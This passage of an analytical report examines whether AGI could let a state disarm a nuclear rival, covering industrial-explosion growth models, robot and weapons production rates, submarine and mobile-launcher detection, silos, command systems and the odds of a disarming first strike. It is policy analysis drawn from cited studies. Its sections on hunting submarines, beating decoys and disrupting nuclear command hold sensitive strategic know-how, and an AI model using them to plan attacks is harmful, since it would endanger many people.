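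## Robotics, factories and the step from design to fielded weapons

A cyberweapon is ready as soon as its code works, but other weapons have to be built. Construction time (F in the earlier calculation) may be a few months for a small drone and more than a decade for a submarine. Large systems that take long to build matter more to the proponents' argument, because a state that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would probably need many satellites, missiles and interceptors.

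### From a finished design to a working force

If an AI designed a better cruise missile, engineers would still have to build and fly a few prototypes. They would then rework the design so that a factory could make thousands of identical missiles. They would also need to order machine tools and find suppliers for engines, guidance systems and explosives. Once the production line was running, building a stockpile would take months or years. Meanwhile, crews would learn to launch and repair the missile, and staff officers would write doctrine, the agreed rules for using it with the rest of the force.

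AI shortens the design stage most. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of searching for a new way to break codes. Half a dozen experts might produce one promising idea a year for about a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so using them makes sense even if each attempt has only a tiny chance of success. The paper applies the same reasoning to other problems whose answers are easy to check, such as designing shaped charges, which focus an explosion to pierce armor. It also includes finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles, although those methods would still need trials at sea.

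Testing is harder to speed up. Simulation can weed out bad designs before anyone builds them, and AI has made some simulations much faster. The Los Alamos paper cites a weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional ones. But engineers still have to fire a real rocket motor, and they can accelerate aging only so much when testing whether its propellant will crack after ten years in storage. To save time, a government can order the factory's tools before the tests end, but it may have to replace them if a test forces a design change.

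Building a laboratory prototype, designing a product fit for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges", according to AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoid robots (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that Tesla took eight months to get from groundbreaking in Shanghai to its first trial cars. They estimate that a robot factory in China would probably take at least six to nine months, even with unlimited money. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although a company can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months.

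Strategic weapons take far longer to produce. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and, as of November 2025, was scheduled to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take ten years. Such schedules slow an attacker as well as a defender if the attack depends on anything comparable. But these are peacetime schedules, and budgeting and contracting take up part of the time, so they don't show how fast a frightened or ambitious government could move.

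In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon attributes much of the delay to organizational problems. Even if AGI had brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work, somebody would still have to turn them into factories and production processes, which involves "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and an armed force would then face thousands more before it had a usable capability. People and departments want different things from these decisions, and each knows things that the others don't. Fearon regards this as a hard limit on what any intelligence can do. He cites Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of mild conditions.

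The theorem supports Fearon's argument less than he suggests. It concerns whether a group's choices can be both coherent and fair, not how quickly the group can choose. One of its conditions is that there be no dictator, so it doesn't constrain a government that lets one office decide everything. In the Second World War, governments redirected whole car industries to military vehicles despite the limits the theorem places on group choice. AI could also make many of the small decisions, if officials trusted it to. Fearon's point about private information holds up better, because even a very intelligent planner will choose badly between two suppliers if both conceal how much they can produce.

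Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect may come from whoever works out how to make a defense industry radically more efficient than anyone else's. He expects success to depend more on the quality of a country's government and society than on its AI.

### How an industrial explosion would work

An industrial explosion is the very fast growth in physical output that would occur once AI and robots could build more factories and robots. Labor limits growth today because a company that builds a second factory also has to find a second workforce. If robots did all the work, factories could build the robots needed to run new factories.

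Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives the most detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work and argues that it could also operate robots, because doing every remote job already requires real-time control and spatial reasoning, and people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, ignoring the cost of power, repairs and the AI that runs it.

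Binder uses the U.S. government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested its output and needed no human workers. It would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Binder assumes no new science and no superintelligence, and finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result.

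A simplified economy with only one product shows what sets the rate. Let n be the amount that a dollar's worth of machinery produces in a year, after making up for its own wear, and let i be the share of this that goes into more machinery. The stock of machinery then grows at the rate

g = i × n

and doubles every 0.69/g years. If n is 0.7 and the economy reinvests everything, it doubles in one year. If people consume four-fifths of the output, it takes five years. Delays in construction lower the rate because the machines that enter service today were paid for by the smaller economy of some time ago. If everything takes L years to build, the rate becomes the solution of

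g = i × n × e^(−gL).

With full reinvestment, a one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from one year to about 1.5 years, and a three-year delay to about 2.4 years.

How much a head start matters depends on the doubling time. Suppose two countries begin at the same size and grow at the same rate, but one starts earlier.

| Head start | Leader's output compared with rival's, if output doubles every year | The same, if output doubles every five years |
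|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.07 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 years | 32 times | 2 times |

Binder notes that a two-year head start would give a fourfold advantage if output doubled every year. If output doubled only every five years, the same head start would give an advantage of about a third, which a rival could offset by spending a larger share of its output on weapons.

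The fourfold advantage would also take years to appear. In Binder's model, the transition starts slowly because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools for making them. Total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, and prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery. During that period, a country two years ahead would have many more robots than its rival but perhaps not many more missiles.

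Critics most often point to energy and raw materials. Robots cannot make ore, the price of ore will jump when everyone wants it, and a new mine takes about three years to open. But an economy can still double in less than three years, since it can open eight mines where it previously opened one, though it has to start them early, when it is much smaller. In the simplified model, a three-year wait for everything would still allow far faster growth than any modern economy's. Binder adds that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth by much. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder also says that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing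 economy, because a building made to last fifty years is a poor investment if the economy will be a thousand times larger in ten.

Another objection is that some work will resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. That holds for work most people can learn quickly, but the argument is weaker for weapons if the remaining task is one few people know how to do, such as certifying a warhead.

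Binder also treats a few years' delay in adopting the technology as negligible compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for an economic forecast but not for judging whether a state would gain a decisive advantage, because its lead over a rival may last only months or a few years, and a delay of that length could use it up.

Some researchers expect much faster growth. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output that doubles every week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision. Only the second phase resembles Binder's calculation, and weekly doubling would need production methods very different from those in the 2017 tables.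 The first phase needs no new robots, so some gain in output could come soon after AGI.

Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. If so, the first country with AGI might not be the first with an army of robots. Growth multiplies whatever industry a country already has, and an authoritarian government may find it easier to hold down consumption and override local objections to construction.

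### What factories produced in 2025 and 2026

China starts with a far larger base of industrial robots than the United States. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59 percent, and the United States almost 38,500. Annual installations are only a rough measure of the size of a country's automated economy, but by that measure the United States would need 3.2 doublings to reach China's level. Even with no growth in China, that would take a little over three years at a doubling time of one year and 16 years at a doubling time of five.

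The world's stock of industrial robots reached 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, a rate that would double them in about ten years. These figures do not look like the start of an industrial explosion, but they mostly cover robot arms doing fixed tasks. Proponents expect the change to come from general-purpose machines that AI can control.

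Output of those machines is growing faster, from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate production in 2025 and how long it would take to double at the growth rate since 2022.

| Product | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

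They warn against extrapolating the humanoid trend, since it is easier to double from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and buyers have mostly wanted them for research or publicity. Growth continued in 2026, with more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months by the research firm Counterpoint's count, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The counts are uncertain. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint's estimate of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000.

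Few of these robots went to factories. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, breaks down Counterpoint's figures for the first half by use. Entertainment, research, education and data collection took more than 60 percent, guiding visitors or shoppers about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent and logistics 5 percent. Manufacturing therefore received fewer than 3,000 humanoids in six months, around 1 percent of the number of conventional industrial robots that factories install in the same time.

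A sale to a factory doesn't prove that the robot can do the job. Elon Musk admitted in January 2026 that effectively none of Tesla's Optimus robots was doing useful work in its factories, according to the trade site RoboHorizon's *The Robotics Bubble Isn't Demos, It's the Deployment Nightmare* (2026). Chinese companies have made some progress since. 杨 reports that AgiBot's robots work on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts, and that Galbot announced in March that its robot had passed acceptance on a production line at the battery maker CATL. But the industrial explosion depends on robots that can run a factory without people, and passing acceptance on one line is far short of that.

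If robots suddenly became good enough, parts would soon run short. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. World output of the scarcest kinds would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it. Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027 and ask how many humanoids a year factories could be making by the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. Binder's forecast of tens of millions "within a few years" is more optimistic, but Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion and leave out robots building robots. Both forecasts allow for a slow start while companies build factories.

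Weapons production has grown faster than robot arm production when governments were desperate. Denain and Rivière calculate that American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but the United States still needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing, despite wartime urgency and government money. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American and European output of artillery shells, which had been flat, grew 1.7-fold a year, doubling about every 16 months. Production of first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers by video, began in artisan workshops and passed 2 million a year.

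So a country without AGI can double its output of a particular weapon in about a year by taking workers and factories from civilian industry, which it can keep doing for several years. Mobilization ends when there is little left to convert, whereas automated factories could keep multiplying. A nuclear-armed state that mobilized early might keep pace with an AGI-equipped rival for much of the slow first stage of an industrial explosion, but it would fall behind if the explosion continued. It would also have to cut its people's consumption much more than the rival would.

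Even a very large advantage in production might not be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that the case for racing assumes that great economic and technological superiority becomes military superiority. That assumption is usually safe against a country without nuclear weapons. Fearon rejects it for nuclear powers, and thinks even an amazing defense industry would not let a state take over or coerce North Korea.

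### Can cheap thinking alone cut costs tenfold?

Pimpale argues that a leading state might not have to wait for better robots. AI could automate the design, systems integration and paperwork that make weapons expensive, and by the mid-2030s cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The state could then afford several giant projects at once. Its rival would lack comparable AI, so the rival's costs would not fall.

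His evidence comes from the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending. Administration, including legal work, finance and sales, makes up 21 to 22 percent. Production, which covers assembly work, manufacturing engineers, materials and bought components, makes up the remaining 31 to 51 percent.

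The arithmetic is the same as for research that has to wait on physical work. If a share s of the cost becomes k times cheaper, the total cost falls to

(1 − s) + s/k

of what it was. Research and administration together make up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending at the two companies. If AI made both ten times cheaper, total cost would fall by a factor of 1.8 at the lower share and 2.7 at the higher. Even if both became free, production would remain, and total cost would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, production would have to become about three times cheaper at the company that spends least on it and five times cheaper at the other, on top of everything else being free.

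Pimpale replies that production costs include a great deal of intellectual work done by suppliers. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera, housing and processor may be worth only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and qualification tests, spread over very few units. If AI cut those costs for suppliers, and for their own suppliers, components would become much cheaper without any new robots.

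The reply allows for a larger cost reduction, but a tenfold one would still be hard to achieve. Suppose that research and administration become free and that components, which make up half of production cost, become ten times cheaper, while assembly and materials cost the same as before. Total cost would then fall by a factor of between three and a half and six. For a tenfold reduction, the costs that AI cannot reduce, along the whole chain of suppliers, must be no more than about a fifth to a third of what the companies now spend on production. The accounts do not separate those costs, so they cannot show whether this condition is met. Qualification also involves physical tests as well as paperwork. Engineers have to shake a star tracker, heat it and expose it to radiation, and Pimpale acknowledges that research budgets also pay for propellant, hardware and test facilities.

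The argument is also weaker for large orders, which spread research costs over more units. If a design costs $1 billion, it adds $10 million to the price of each of a hundred interceptors, but only $100,000 to each of ten thousand. Pimpale's projects would involve thousands of satellites and interceptors, so research would already be a small part of the unit price. The rest would be mostly materials and factory work, where cheaper research helps least and better robots help most. Pimpale's star tracker example supports this point equally well, since a large enough order would reduce the tracker's price without any AI.

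Defense equipment may offer larger savings than commercial rockets. Pimpale notes that it requires more documentation, and that contractors pay higher wages because their staff need security clearances, whereas a government would have to clear an AI only once. These savings depend on government inspectors accepting documents and tests prepared by an AI. A threefold or fivefold reduction in cost would still matter a great deal to a defense ministry, but it may not reverse the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's illustration, the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000.

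### Building where rivals can see

Other countries can see big projects coming. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and about 40,000 construction workers. Foreign satellites would photograph the sites long before the first robots came out. A country would also have to launch thousands of satellites or orbital interceptors in full view.

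Rivals can therefore start adapting early, and Pimpale expects them to react before any such project is complete. They might enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time leaders have to decide, or rely more on launching missiles at the first warning of an attack. They might also interfere with the leading state's satellites or attack the chip and AI industries behind the buildup. Some of these responses need no AI and would take far less time than the project that provoked them, though several would make an accidental war more likely.

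Smaller weapons are easier to hide. Ukraine's drone makers began without purpose-built factories, and a company that refits a car plant may change little that a satellite can see. Civilian industry also provides cover, because factories that make robots for building houses can make robots for building missiles. A state might expand these factories openly for ordinary commercial reasons and convert them later. If the work resembled refitting a car plant, the conversion would take six to ten months. A rival that waited to see missiles coming off the line would have lost most of its warning time. If it reacted to the factories themselves, it might start an arms race over a purely commercial expansion.

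## Finding and destroying a rival's nuclear forces

Millions of new missiles and drones would help a state disarm a nuclear rival only if it knew where to send them. A disarming first strike, which the literature often calls a "splendid" first strike, destroys or disables all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles rely on hiding, missiles in silos rely on concrete and on being launched before they are hit, and command networks rely on duplication. An AI that defeated one of these protections would therefore not necessarily defeat the others.

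### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise a submarine makes, but a single listener can tell only the direction of the noise, not its distance. Active sonar finds the distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. But a submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the submarine, as Stefanick explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), the study behind the 20-year forecast that Winter-Levy cites.

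Any sensor used to hunt submarines has to pick out a rare, faint signal from constant noise. Suppose a system searches 10 million square kilometers of ocean for five submarines, one square kilometer at a time. If one empty square in 10,000 produces a false alarm, each sweep yields about 1,000 false contacts and at most five real ones. Making the system less sensitive would produce fewer false contacts, but it would also miss more submarines.

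The case for AI rests largely on combining sensors. If a second sensor is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only one empty square in 100 million. A false contact then appears in about one sweep in ten. But a decoy that mimics both a submarine's sound and its effect on the earth's magnetic field would trigger both sensors.

Search also takes time. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometers of sea, roughly the area he assumes for Russian or Chinese patrols. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometers an hour, hears everything within 10 kilometers and never raises a false alarm. Covering the area once takes 63 days. If the missile submarines move at random, they can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, and the chance of having found a given one after t days is

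1 − e^(−t/63).

That chance reaches 95 percent after about 190 days. A 95 percent chance of having found all five takes about 290 days.

A proponent would reply that these are today's numbers. Search time falls in proportion to the number of hunters and to how far each can hear, so ten times as many hunters, each hearing ten times as far, would need about three days. Adding hunters seems more plausible than improving their hearing. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study's estimate that an American towed sonar in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, would hear a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometers. The hunters would also have to follow each submarine they found until the attack, which requires them to be quieter than their target and at least as fast.

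The defender also searches for the vessels hunting its missile submarines. If its seabed sensors come across hunters three times as often as hunters come across missile submarines, the defender finds a hunter first 75 percent of the time. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a follower past the sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing". Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, known as bastions, where sensors, mines and aircraft are easy to supply. American missile submarines rely instead on the size of the ocean, roaming tens of millions of square kilometers. If submarines became easy to find at sea, a state could move them inland. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon passes on a suggestion that they could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

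A navy can be unaware that a rival is tracking its submarines, as the Soviet navy was during part of the Cold War. According to *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, by the American defense think tank CSBA, U.S. forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments from the early 1960s to the late 1970s and stood ready to attack them. This advantage began to erode in the mid-1970s, after John Walker's spy ring told Moscow how easy its submarines were to hear. The Soviets then made them quieter. Stefanick quotes David Jeremiah, a former commander of the U.S. Pacific Fleet, who recalled being able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

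Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, whose research on this period Winter-Levy summarized for 80,000 Hours, think the Soviets were slow to adapt in how they built and used their submarines. Geography also helped the Americans, because Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy adds that the advantage never gave the Americans the ability to launch a disarming first strike. Still, the Soviets took more than a decade to adapt, and proponents' argument would require a much shorter delay after a fast takeoff.

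### Satellites, lasers and undersea drones

Pimpale thinks a state with a large AI lead could expose submarines by building three expensive systems that are already technically possible. The first is a large constellation of satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. Radar cannot detect a submarine at depth, but in some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a constellation in 2028.

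Missile submarines patrol slowly and at depth, which makes their wakes weakest. Stefanick cites Chinese simulations in which the chance of detection drops sharply when the submarine slows, dives deeper or sails in strong wind. More satellites would give AI more images to compare, which might help it recover some weak signals. But Stefanick finds no evidence that any orbiting radar can reliably detect slow, deep submarines while keeping false alarms low.

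Pimpale's second system is a satellite that would fire laser pulses into the sea and measure the light that comes back. In clear weather, it could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters. Stefanick calculates that the satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second, because in low orbit it moves about 7 kilometers a second and it might need to land three pulses on a hull 10 meters wide. At one joule per pulse, that requires a 2-kilowatt laser, which is powerful but much weaker than a laser weapon.

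Clouds and false contacts are harder to overcome than the power requirement. Average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait ranges from 50 to nearly 80 percent, and even a brief gap in the data can cause a tracked submarine to be lost. Any object 10 meters across would look like a submarine. The returning light is so weak that a modest upward-pointing lamp on the surface could drown it out or imitate it.

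Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only occasionally, so the third system, a fleet of undersea drones, would have to track them. Winter-Levy objects that the number of drones would be enormous, that most have little endurance, and that some would have to work in contested waters, where the other side could sabotage them. Stefanick estimates that covering 10 million square kilometers would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. A drone following a submarine would eventually have to hand over to another, and he assumes it could signal another drone up to 10 kilometers away, so he spaces the drones that far apart on a grid.

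A grid of 100,000 drones would be impractical for any navy today, but not for the economy that proponents expect. If each drone cost $1 million, the grid would cost $100 billion, about a tenth of what the United States expects to spend on its nuclear forces over a decade. The limited communication range is harder to overcome. Stefanick considers 10 kilometers generous, and a signal loud enough to travel that far would warn the submarine. If quiet signals reached only 1 kilometer, the grid would need 10 million drones. A Russian or Chinese bastion covers a smaller area, but the defender can hunt the drones there from the air, the surface and the seabed.

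Aircraft can detect the magnetic disturbance of a submarine's steel hull from about a kilometer away, and some people claim that quantum sensors could do so from 6 kilometers. That would require a sensor 216 times as sensitive, because the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such sensors also pick up vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic clutter. More sensitive sensors are also easier to deceive with magnetic decoys.

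The most recent study of the whole field, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), examined quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and that the improvement was incremental. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. But *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from Australia's National Security College, describes the question as increasingly contested, and a panel of experts that the college assembled in 2020 thought the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s.

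These forecasts are in calendar years, so they are open to the objection Pruet and colleagues raised about research that runs ten times faster. The physical limits don't depend on the pace of research. Light will still scatter in cloud, and magnetic fields will still fade with the cube of distance. Faster research is much more likely to overcome the engineering limits, such as the endurance of drones.

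### Mobile launchers

Russian and Chinese crews hide their missile trucks under netting or bridges, or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. Trucks are far easier to see than submarines, so an attacker's problem is knowing where all of them are at once.

Finding missile launchers on land suits AI better than finding submarines. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already supply more data than analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI would have plenty of images to learn from. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long writes that the American agency in charge of satellite imagery already does much of its first processing with machine learning, because people cannot keep up with the volume. Pimpale would use his radar satellites to find launchers as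 well as submarines.

An attacker doesn't need an exact position if it is willing to bombard the area around the last one. A launcher that drives at speed v for a time t after the last sighting can be anywhere in a circle of area

π(vt)².

Halving t cuts the area to a quarter, so an AI that reads images faster can save an attacker many warheads. One of the simplest countermeasures is to drive faster, because a launcher that doubles its speed restores the original area. The time t also includes the missile's flight, which better analysis cannot shorten, although an attacker might learn to redirect warheads in flight.

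Lalwani, drawing on a paper by the nuclear analyst Thomas MacDonald, told 80,000 Hours about other countermeasures. A country can string nets over roads, build decoy vehicles, or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. Nets and decoys are cheap and don't require AI. If 900 convincing decoys accompany 100 real launchers, an attacker has to tell them apart or attack ten times as many targets.

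To be convincing, a decoy might have to imitate a launcher for months, including its radio traffic, fuel deliveries and visits to a repair depot. An AI that watched all of these might notice a difference that no human analyst would. Decoys are therefore more likely to work against an AI that reads images quickly than against one that understands how a missile brigade operates. Rodriguez, the interviewer, was struck that the defense might depend on AI continuing to struggle to see through chicken wire. The defender can also make the real launchers behave more like decoys, with fewer signals and irregular depot visits, but this makes the force harder to control and more prone to accidents.

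### Silos

Silo locations are known, and only a nearly direct hit destroys a silo. AI would therefore help mostly by making missiles more accurate and cheaper to produce. Pimpale cites 2017 work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that modern missiles are far more precise than Cold War ones. If missiles landed within a few meters of their targets, an attacker could use much smaller warheads that produce little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and thinks this would weaken the taboo against nuclear attack.

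The estimate assumes that the attacker knows exactly where every target is. If it has to bombard hundreds of square kilometers to hit each truck, it will need more and larger warheads, and the toll will rise.

The best way to protect missiles in silos is to launch them before the enemy's warheads arrive. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, meaning when satellites and radars detect an attack. Missiles take up to about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, which would leave leaders almost no time to decide whether to launch.

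AI might help the defender by assessing warnings faster. Long thinks it could do this by combining sensor data with records of earlier launches, and that the added risk of a false alarm is probably modest. But a state that launches on warning has only minutes to make a judgment on which its survival depends. Participants in the roundtable that led to the Federation of American Scientists' paper worried that AI might push countries to use their weapons early for fear of losing them. Missiles in silos can therefore still deter an attack while becoming more dangerous to everyone, including the state that owns them.

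### Command and communications

An attacker could avoid much of this work by stopping the rival's order to fire. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including infrared satellites, radars, aircraft and ground stations. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 meters underground. Winter-Levy points out that AI would help little against these bunkers, because the difficulty is in disabling them rather than finding them. Even a direct nuclear hit would probably leave them working.

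Cyberattack is the more plausible route, and Winter-Levy considers it the hardest to assess. Vulnerabilities almost certainly exist. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed that AI can discover software flaws. He doubts that an attacker could take over a warning system outright, but thinks the attacker could confuse or delay it.

Winter-Levy sees several obstacles to a cyberattack on nuclear networks. These are probably among a state's best defended networks, with duplicate channels running on different software, and the defender will have its own AI looking for flaws. An attacker would probably need lasting access, which the defender might discover and treat as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, and a replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of how the network works, which is a closely guarded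 secret.

Fearon adds that states can air-gap their systems more strictly, cutting every connection to outside networks. Orders to submarines and trucks must still travel by radio, but he expects strong encryption combined with random code tables on paper to protect those orders. An air gap does not help if the attacker reaches the equipment before it is installed or reaches the people who maintain it.

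The attacker might not need to disable the command system for long. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay whose author expects AI to become far more capable than people, doubts that an attack on command systems could prevent retaliation altogether. The essay considers it more realistic to block decisions for a few minutes or hours, which would give the attacker time to hunt the remaining weapons. Half an hour would be enough for silos, because the attacker's warheads would arrive before the order to launch. A few hours would help against missiles on trucks but would hardly matter against submarines if finding them takes weeks.

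Some states have also arranged to retaliate without an order. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to fire. The United States has at times delegated launch authority to lower commanders. Soviet leaders did not trust their military enough to do that, so they built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. Once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Long suspects that a leader who trusts neither generals nor successors might one day want an AI copy of himself to decide whether to retaliate.

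Such arrangements greatly reduce the value of killing leaders or cutting cables, but only if the weapons survive. They also create a new danger, because a commander or machine may start a war by wrongly determining that their country has been destroyed.

### The chance of destroying everything

The more targets an attacker must destroy, the more reliable the attack on each one has to be. Suppose a country has six missile submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, ignoring its silos and bombers. If the attacker destroys each target with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 106 is p^106.

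| Success rate against each target | Chance of destroying all 106 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 34% | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.95% | 95% | 0.05 |

An attacker that succeeds 99 times out of 100 against each target therefore has only about a one-in-three chance of disarming its rival. The earlier break-even formula, again leaving out the cost of the attempt, would require victory to be worth almost twice the damage from retaliation. If the chance of disarming the rival were 95 percent, victory would have to be worth only a nineteenth of that damage. The damage would also depend on which targets survived, since Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

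The assumption of independence is unrealistic, however, and dropping it can help the attacker. Suppose the success rate is still 99 percent for each target, but all failures share one cause, such as a software fault with a 1 percent chance of occurring. The attack then has a 99 percent chance of destroying every target and a 1 percent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still about one. If half of the risk is shared and half is independent for each target, the chance of destroying every target is about 58 percent.

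In practice, these outcomes are likely to share causes. One advance in sonar might expose all six submarines, and one error about how the enemy uses tunnels might spare dozens of launchers. The 34 percent figure applies when many small things can go wrong separately. A planner with superb AI might have removed most of those small faults and be left with a few large uncertainties, so the figure does not prove that a disarming strike is a bad bet.

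Those large uncertainties limit the chance of total success, however accurate the missiles are. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has a countermeasure the attacker has not thought of, the chance of total success cannot exceed 90 percent. Attacking submarines, launchers, silos and command networks also requires different breakthroughs. An attacker with an independent 90 percent chance of success against each would have a 66 percent chance of succeeding against all four. If attacks on many weapons rely on the same assumption and it is wrong, most of the arsenal may survive rather than one missile.

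A missile defense could catch a few survivors, which would relax these requirements.

### Whether any computer could solve the problem

Some skeptics think better AI would not help enough because the calculation is too hard. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes this argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). In Fearon's summary, Geist holds that combining data from many sensors well enough for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no computer could finish large cases. Fearon also reports a stronger version of the argument, that results from computer science make it certain AGI will fail at this task.

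Identical trucks are hard to track by satellite because the number of possible matches grows quickly with each pass. If a satellite sees ten trucks in one pass and ten in the next, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the first set to the second. A third pass raises the number of possible histories to about 13 trillion. Computers can find the best match between two passes without checking every possibility, but computer scientists class the general problem with three or more passes as intractable.

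A complexity result of that kind cannot show that any particular country's launchers are safe, because it concerns exact answers to the hardest cases as the problem grows without limit. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is intractable in the same sense, yet computers have found the best route through tens of thousands of cities. Real launchers are limited in number, keep mostly to roads and cannot jump from place to place, so most of the 13 trillion histories would require trucks to drive at unrealistic speeds. An attacker could also settle for an answer that is very probably right. Winter-Levy, who shares most of the skeptics' conclusions, said he did not know whether he would go as far as Geist.

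Geist's argument is stronger when the defender can choose the problem the attacker has to solve. Ordinary problems are often easy because nobody has tried to make them hard, but a country that wants to hide its launchers can make them harder to find by sending them through tunnels in groups, mixing them with decoys and varying how they operate.

A lack of information is a more serious limit than a lack of computing power. If two identical trucks enter a tunnel and later leave by different exits, and nothing in the data distinguishes them, no amount of computing can determine which is which. Similarly, Stefanick argues that programs for tracking submarines can fail even with unlimited computing once false alarms become dense enough. But he adds that the threshold depends on the sensors, the surroundings and the target's behavior, so this does not prove that submarines are safe in general.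 A state that cannot overcome this limit with more computing might still do so with better sensors.

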